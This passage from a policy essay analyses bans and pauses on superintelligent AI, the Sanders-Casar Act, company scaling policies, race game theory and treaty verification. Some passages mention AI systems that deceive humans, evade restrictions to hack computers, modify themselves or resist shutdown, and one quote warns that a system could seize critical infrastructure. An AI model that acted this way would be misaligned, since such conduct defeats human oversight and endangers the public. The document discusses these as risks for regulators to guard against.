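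- a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks
- a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity

A system would be illegal if it met either condition. An AI scientist that outperformed people at most kinds of thinking would be illegal even if it were completely obedient and couldn't harm anyone, and so would a narrower system that could wipe out humanity, even if it were bad at other tasks.

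The first definition sets a lower bar than usual because it requires a system to beat humans at only most tasks, not nearly all. It is also unclear about which humans to use for the comparison. A model might beat the average adult at most written tasks and still lose to specialists in many of them. The sponsors had announced a broader version earlier that month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

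The second definition is closer to the reason for the ban, since it describes an ability to cause an existential catastrophe. But nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. Testers would have to infer this from simpler abilities, such as breaking into computers or designing a virus, and experts might disagree about whether a system with those abilities also had the forbidden one.

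The Act would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which a summary of the bill defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, as Stan reports. The EU uses the same compute threshold to impose testing and reporting duties rather than a pause. The bill's threshold is a tenth of the one California uses for its reporting duties, whereas Heim and Koessler recommend higher compute thresholds for stricter rules.

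The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The length of the pause would depend more on politics than on safety research, because neither condition for ending it requires the danger to have decreased. A president who wanted faster development could fill the department quickly and approve undemanding rules, while one who wanted to stop AI could leave posts empty, and the pause might continue for years.

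### Prison and dissolution

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to MeriTalk, companies could face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

These penalties would be much harder to treat as a business expense than the $3 million maximum fine in New York's law. Prison can also deter people when the threat of damages can't. An executive at a company close to bankruptcy might gamble with its money, but would still have a personal reason to avoid 20 years in prison.

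The threat of criminal penalties deters people only if they can tell when they are about to break the law, which is harder with a capability limit than with a compute cap. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen objects that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, someone is usually reckless if they know about a substantial risk and ignore it. That is a demanding standard for developers, but a ban limited to deliberate violations would be easy to evade, because a company could train ever larger models and say it had never meant any of them to be superintelligent.

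### Would the Act outlaw today's AI?

The bill doesn't wait for superintelligence to appear. It also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six on its list. Reason and Roll Call between them describe these five:

- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
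- the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

Any one of the listed traits would make a system illegal. According to Schlangen, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Someone who downloaded an open model with a listed trait could therefore break the law without having trained anything.

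These traits provide a safety margin. If a system that can do AI research might build a more powerful successor, stopping at the first system keeps developers further from the danger. Including internal use also makes sense, because a company could otherwise use an unreleased system to build a more powerful one.

But the systems in use may already have passed the margin. Schlangen points to the sponsors' own press release, which says that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of this acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

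Doubling the pace of progress may or may not count as "greatly" accelerating research. Schlangen argues that this doesn't matter, since the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, with no such qualification. A court might read "automate" to mean automating the whole process, from choosing a question to training the next model, and current models might then lack that trait. But the bill would still cover a model that can break into computers, and the narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' description of what models can already do.

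When Casar introduced the bill, he told reporters that it wouldn't pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. He was right about the pause, which exempts systems trained with less than 10^25 operations. But this doesn't answer Schlangen's objection, because the ban on precursor traits depends on what a system can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

A better reply might be that companies could keep their models if they removed the forbidden traits. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. This may be feasible for some traits. For example, a developer could leave material on dangerous viruses out of a model's training data. Removing the ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because the programming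 skill needed to build a payroll system also helps in training a model.

The list is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill. After the pause, the department would issue charters for advanced AI, but if most advanced models have at least one listed trait, it could legally approve few of them. Congress could fix this by requiring a trait to reach a specified level. For weapons, the law might cover a system that gives a novice substantial help and exempt one that only repeats what is in a textbook. The law would then depend on measuring each trait, with all the problems of testing for capabilities.

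In November 2026, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He hoped some Republicans might support it. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the original Act. According to Schlangen, that Act mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

### Why ban superintelligence for good?

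The sponsors mainly want to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders also says that a handful of chief executives shouldn't write their own rules when the future of humanity is at stake. This second reason resembles the argument from consent. It supports public control of AI more clearly than a permanent ban, because it would no longer apply if the public had a real say and voted to go ahead.

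Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes two AI company employees who support the bill for quite different reasons. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". His argument is close to Jonas's ban on wagers, because he accepts that the benefits could be enormous and still rejects the gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the present course will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Someone who believes that can support a ban on ordinary cost-benefit grounds. Scholz calls a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which leaves open what should happen later.

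Critics have objected that the ban would give up the benefits of more capable AI, that it would be permanent, and that one country would impose it alone. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" in a statement (ITIF, 2026). He said more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

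The point about lower costs won't persuade anyone who thinks survival may not be traded for economic gain. The point about medicine is stronger, because in Jones's model longer lives justify far more risk than wealth does. Even so, a government would need some idea of the risk from superintelligence before it could use that result to reject the ban.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, objects to the ban's duration. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country but accepts that a pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, until people have much better ideas about how to regulate AI and make it safe. He also wants an AI agency. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a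 more measured approach".

Marcus's objection to permanence is strong. If researchers proved that a system would stay under human control and carried almost no risk, the sponsors' main reason for the ban would be gone, but the ban would remain. The sponsors could reply that a ban with conditions for lifting it invites constant lobbying over whether they have been met, and that Congress can always repeal the law. But that argument is about how institutions behave, and it doesn't show that superintelligence would be unacceptable even if it were safe.

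The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti notes. It would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American ban wouldn't depend on them.

### Britain's argument from security

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British lawmakers have a bill of their own. One of its supporters, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, told colleagues that superintelligence built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He said it would answer to nobody and could seize critical infrastructure or run influence operations, and concluded that Britain couldn't be truly sovereign if it allowed such a threat to develop.

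ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti leads, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. The sovereignty argument may appeal to politicians who would dismiss talk of extinction, because governments are already responsible for keeping hostile forces off national territory.

National security is a weaker basis for an absolute limit than the principle that nobody may gamble with humanity's survival. If a rival state were about to build superintelligence, ministers might decide that national security required Britain to have one too, while the principle would still forbid it. The speaker's partial answer is that an uncontrollable system would threaten the country that built it as much as anyone else. But that answer depends on the system being uncontrollable, and a government in a race might persuade itself that its own wasn't.

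### Slowing development without a fixed line

Other proposals restrict AI companies without permanently banning a particular capability. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March, before the superintelligence bill. It would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Construction sites are easy to see, so inspectors would have little trouble enforcing it. But companies could still train more powerful models in their existing data centres, especially if they installed better chips.

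Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

In Gan's rough model, at the pace he assumes, such a wait would halve the danger if it lasted 90 days and the company devoted all its compute to safety research. A 60-day wait would reduce the danger by a little over a third. The gain would be smaller if the company put only half its effort into safety. If the next model were three times as dangerous, even 90 days wouldn't offset the increase.

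The power to block training could matter more than the wait. An official who used it would impose a hard limit on a particular project, but the decision would depend on a judgment of that project's risk, and the official could weigh its benefits unless the law said otherwise. Amodei's plan, like the cap of 1% existential risk a month, is designed to let development continue.

California's SB 27, from December 2026, is also meant to slow companies down without outlawing a fixed level of capability. It combines a cap on research compute with a deployment lag. Capping research compute slows the improvement of models more directly than capping all compute, because companies can keep serving customers with their existing models.

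### Which limits are absolute?

The proposals look similar when they are described as bans, but they differ in what could bring them to an end.

| Proposal | Line | When the limit would end | Could economic benefits alone end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | No |
| Aguirre's caps | 10^27 FLOP to train; 10^20 operations a second to run | When countries agree to lift them | Not on his reasoning, but governments could agree for any reason |
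| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP | When development can go ahead without catastrophic risk | No |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Superintelligence, or any of six precursor traits | Never, unless Congress repeals it | No |
| Sanders-Casar pause | 10^25 operations | When the new department has staff and rules | Its conditions mention neither benefits nor risk |
| Data centre moratorium | New AI data centres | When Congress passes protective legislation | Possibly, since Congress would choose what protection is enough |

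The 2025 statement, MIRI's draft and the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence are absolute in the strict sense, because no forecast of growth would meet their conditions for lifting the limit. Aguirre's caps would also be absolute if the countries that adopted them followed his reasoning. The Sanders-Casar pause is a hard but temporary limit. The plans from Amodei and California restrict the pace of development without setting a permanent limit.

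The Sanders-Casar ban is permanent, which is stricter than an absolute threshold has to be. The 2025 statement and MIRI's draft allow the limit to change when the danger falls, but the Sanders-Casar ban makes no exception for proof of safety, just as it makes none for promised profit.

None of these texts could bind a future legislature by itself. Congress can repeal a statute by an ordinary vote for any reason, including economic ones, and countries can usually withdraw from a treaty. A constitutional amendment would be harder to undo, but none of these proposals centers on one. So in practice, a limit would stay absolute only as long as enough people accepted the reasons for it.

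Few of the authors give an absolute reason for their limits. MIRI objects to the "premature" creation of superintelligence, Aguirre would wait until people judge it safe enough, and Sanders stresses that companies admit they are losing control. All three could hold these views and still accept some risk to survival for a large enough gain, if they thought the present risk was far too high. Cerón Uribe, who refuses to play "such games", comes closest to saying that the size of the gain doesn't matter.

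## Would an absolute limit hold under competition?

An absolute limit probably wouldn't last if only one country or company observed it. It could still lower the danger for a while, especially if the leader adopted it, because rivals learn from the leader's progress. A lasting limit needs an agreement whose members can catch each other cheating, and cheating becomes harder to catch as chips become more common and algorithms improve.

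### Why rivals race towards a shared danger

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a game in which two countries each choose whether to pause frontier AI or advance. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4. If both pause or both advance, they share control equally, so each gets 2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The table gives country A's payoff first.

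| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A and B are in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get from a joint pause.

Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and the dilemma depends on them. If advancing alone carried more than a 34% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%, each country would rather pause as long as the other did. Each would still advance if it expected the other to, so a pause would depend on each country trusting the other to keep to it.

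A government that gave survival absolute priority would always pause, because pausing halves the risk of catastrophe whatever its rival does. If the rival ignored the limit, pausing would cut the risk from 40% to 20%, but the government that paused would get a payoff of 0.6, the lowest in the table.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a later stage, when both rivals are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The winner gets a prize V and pays a cost I. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise both sides suffer a loss D. If the loser gets nothing when the system is safe, the expected payoffs are:

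- πV − (1 − π)D − I for deploying first
- −(1 − π)D for letting the rival deploy first

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether a developer deploys first or lets its rival do so, so it doesn't affect which option is better. Suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 10, the chance of safety is 80% and a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000. Deploying first has an expected payoff of −130, and letting the rival go first has one of −200. If the loss from a disaster is 10,000, the payoffs are −1,930 and −2,000. Going first is better by 70 however large that loss is. Tan calls the conditions in which rivals deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region".

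Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to survive if the other side also holds back, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. In the AGI model, holding back offers no protection because the rival is about to deploy anyway. If both could hold back, each would get 0, which is far better than −130. The result therefore depends on the assumption that nobody can stop the race, which the model doesn't prove.

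The race gets worse when developers trust themselves more than their rivals. If the rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, letting the rival deploy first has an expected payoff of −300, and the advantage of deploying first grows from 70 to 170. If a disaster would be ten times as bad, the advantage grows to 1,070. A developer who greatly fears catastrophe can therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

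One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the first example, promising the loser about 49% of it would remove the incentive to deploy before deployment is in the two sides' joint interest.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

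The model is more encouraging about restraint by a single company. If one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. This result doesn't cover a company that stops altogether. The model also suggests that when there are only a few companies, cutting their resources can backfire because they may cut safety work as well as speed.

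### Experiments with known and unknown danger points

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether fear of a shared disaster makes people cooperate. They divided 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying any, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

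When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, 18 of the 20 groups avoided the loss. Knowing the exact size of the loss made little difference. When they knew only that the required number was between 100 and 200, all 20 groups suffered the loss. Those groups proposed higher targets, averaging about 167 chips, but bought only about 79.

The students' incentives explain the difference. If 150 chips are enough and the other nine players have bought 135, the last player can save €15 by spending €6. If the danger point could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains 20 cents from that chip, 15 from the lower risk and 5 from the payment, but may have to spend €1 on it, even though it is worth €2 to the group as a whole.

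In theory, the group can sustain full cooperation if the range of possible danger points is no wider than

X/(c − b),

where X is each player's loss, c is the cost of an expensive chip and b is the payment each player gets per chip. Here that is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, with ten groups for each:

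| Possible danger point | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 chips and one of 20, as the theory predicted.

Uncertainty about the danger point in AI is much wider than this, which seems bad for a treaty's chances. A legislature can write an exact number of FLOP into law, but everyone will know that the danger may begin elsewhere, so a government tempted to go slightly over the limit can tell itself that nothing will happen.

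The comparison is less discouraging if governments believe they could lose everything. In the formula, a loss 100 times larger makes the tolerable range 100 times wider. Governments that gave survival absolute priority would cooperate no matter how uncertain they were. Those that thought a catastrophe very unlikely would discount the loss and behave more like the students.

Other differences make an AI limit harder to maintain. The students could make up for one another's small contributions, whereas one developer could cause an AI catastrophe even if all the others stopped. Also, no student could gain power over the others by letting the group fail. But governments can watch each other for years and punish cheating, while the students made a single anonymous decision.

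An uncertain danger threshold may still be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they know of none.

Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the danger point is known and the stakes are high, "nature herself enforces an agreement". When the danger point isn't known, governments have to enforce the agreement themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries that didn't join. Members of an AI treaty could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members.

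### What inspectors can establish

Inspectors can confirm that a declared data centre follows the rules much more easily than they can confirm that a country has no undeclared ones. Ansari notes that electricity records and infrared images can reveal large computing sites. But inspectors can't tell from electricity use alone whether a site is training AI or doing other work, such as climate modelling, and nobody has published an estimate of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

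Ansari assesses 20 hardware-based methods of control and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed, including cryptographic proof of how a model was trained and chips that count their own operations. Ansari considers tamper-proof equipment unrealistic and recommends equipment that reveals tampering, the approach nuclear inspectors take. That can work for an absolute limit only if the equipment reveals tampering early enough for other countries to act before the forbidden system exists.

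Governments may also refuse to let inspectors into military sites, where they could hide chips or run a secret programme. Barnett, who works at MIRI, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. He adds that relatively few researchers can advance frontier AI, so other countries might notice if a secret project recruited them.

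Nuclear history gives some grounds for optimism. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems in verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation includes finding ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that testing and installing such methods takes a long time, so governments that wait for a disaster may start too late.

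### Why agreements become harder to keep

Barnett's *The Closing Window* sorts threats to future control by how easily governments could reverse them. A country that refuses inspections can later accept them. Chips would be difficult to collect after they have spread around the world. Erasing knowledge of a more efficient training method, or recalling a dangerous model after its release, would be almost impossible. Economic dependence on AI could also make voters and companies less willing to accept a halt.

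Nobody knows in advance which step will make control impossible, so Barnett wants governments to act early. They could track chips, stop chip production from spreading to more countries and develop monitoring equipment. These measures would cost much less than a ban. This is a strong argument for preserving the ability to stop, but it doesn't settle whether governments should stop now.

Gan identifies another problem, which arises even if every country keeps its promise at first. Suppose the leader stops when it is six months ahead. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. That help fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

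During a joint pause, both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating one year into the pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, while one that started after two years would need 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and respond.

If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they discover it within w months is

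1 − e^(−mw).

In the payoff table, a country gets 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 2.5 if it keeps the agreement. If the other country catches the cheating in time, both start racing and the cheater gets 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than keeping the agreement, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

As w shrinks, keeping that 32% chance requires more intensive and more expensive monitoring. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the cost outweighs the benefit of cooperating. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any of these.

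Anyone who wanted an absolute limit would worry about this kind of deterrence, because a country that tried to cheat would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 5% in the first year would take about 4.5 times as much monitoring as the countries in the example are willing to pay for. Governments that gave survival absolute priority would pay more, but both sides would have to share that priority.

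The dates shouldn't be taken literally, because they depend on invented payoffs and on Gan's assumption that losing the lead is a disaster in itself. Yet in the same model, a leader that ignored the cheating throughout a planned three-year pause would fall behind temporarily but still reach the most advanced level first after resuming work. Freezing the number of chips would presumably stop the countdown to those dates, but it would also stop much harmless computing.

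### Company promises to stop

AI companies' safety policies offer some evidence of how limits hold up under competition. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the safeguards were meant to keep risk at an acceptable level and that the company had promised a pause.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help.

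The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally", but it promises to follow them when it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, although it accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen".

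Under the policy, Anthropic's risk reports will also explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. An absolute threshold would rule out weighing economic benefits against those risks. Anthropic (2026) made clear in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but that is much weaker than a promise to do so. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments.

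When OpenAI introduced version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions a further condition, that overall risk must not increase. Taken strictly, this condition would rarely allow weaker safeguards, since a second dangerous system usually adds some risk.

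In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company temporarily slowed down, which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The company added stronger safeguards, but a limit isn't absolute if the company that set it can rewrite it when its models get there.

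OpenAI made this decision without any agreement that its competitors would stop too, so competition does not make every pause impossible. But the pause covered one stage of training and lasted two weeks, and the company decided when to resume. During the August pause, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, was already discussing the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

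A national law would solve part of the problem, because a company that stopped would know that its domestic competitors had to stop too. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may be why some companies call for regulation while spending billions on the race. But a national law can't bind foreign rivals.

### If we stop, will others just go ahead?

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. When people ask why developers don't just stop, the usual answer, according to the essay, is "if we don't build it, then they will".

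That answer is partly right. In Gan's model, a leader that stops alone for more than a year loses its lead. Slowing down under a monthly risk ceiling makes the leader's own programme safer but raises the total risk to the world, because the ceiling slows the leader most in the late stages, when a follower that catches up would also have very capable systems.

But in the same model, a temporary pause by the leader can greatly reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. The risk is 80% if both countries race at full speed, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, and 27% if both pause. These figures assume that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, even a joint pause of two years leaves a 79% risk.

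In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing isn't even in a country's own interest. They think it greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, including through nuclear instability, and they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser. If they are right about domination, Tan's model exaggerates the pressure to deploy, because it assumes the loser gets almost nothing.

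Someone who believes in a duty not to impose deadly risks can instead reply that if it is wrong to risk the lives of eight billion people without their consent, a rival's willingness to do so doesn't make it right. Similarly, a hired killer can't excuse a murder by saying that someone else would have taken the job.

The harder case is a developer that expects to be safer than its rival. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams objected to utilitarianism partly because it implies that George should obviously accept. Williams thought that what George himself does matters, as well as what happens as a result.

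Suppose a rival is about to build a system with a 20% risk of extinction, and we could build one first with a 10% risk. If ours would stop the rival's, the lexical rule requires building it, because that halves the total risk. Jonas would still refuse, and so would anyone who thinks nobody may impose such a risk. If ours wouldn't stop the rival's and the two risks were independent, building ours would raise the total risk from 20% to 28%, so everyone who gives survival priority should oppose building it.

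The argument from rivals therefore needs evidence that the rival will go ahead, that its system will be more dangerous than ours, and that building ours will stop it. The claim that "they will build it anyway" supports only the first.

Even an absolute threshold could allow an exception for preventing a rival from building a more dangerous system, because that isn't an economic reason. Before allowing the exception, a government should offer the rival a joint pause that both could verify. It should also judge the evidence itself instead of relying on companies that stand to profit.
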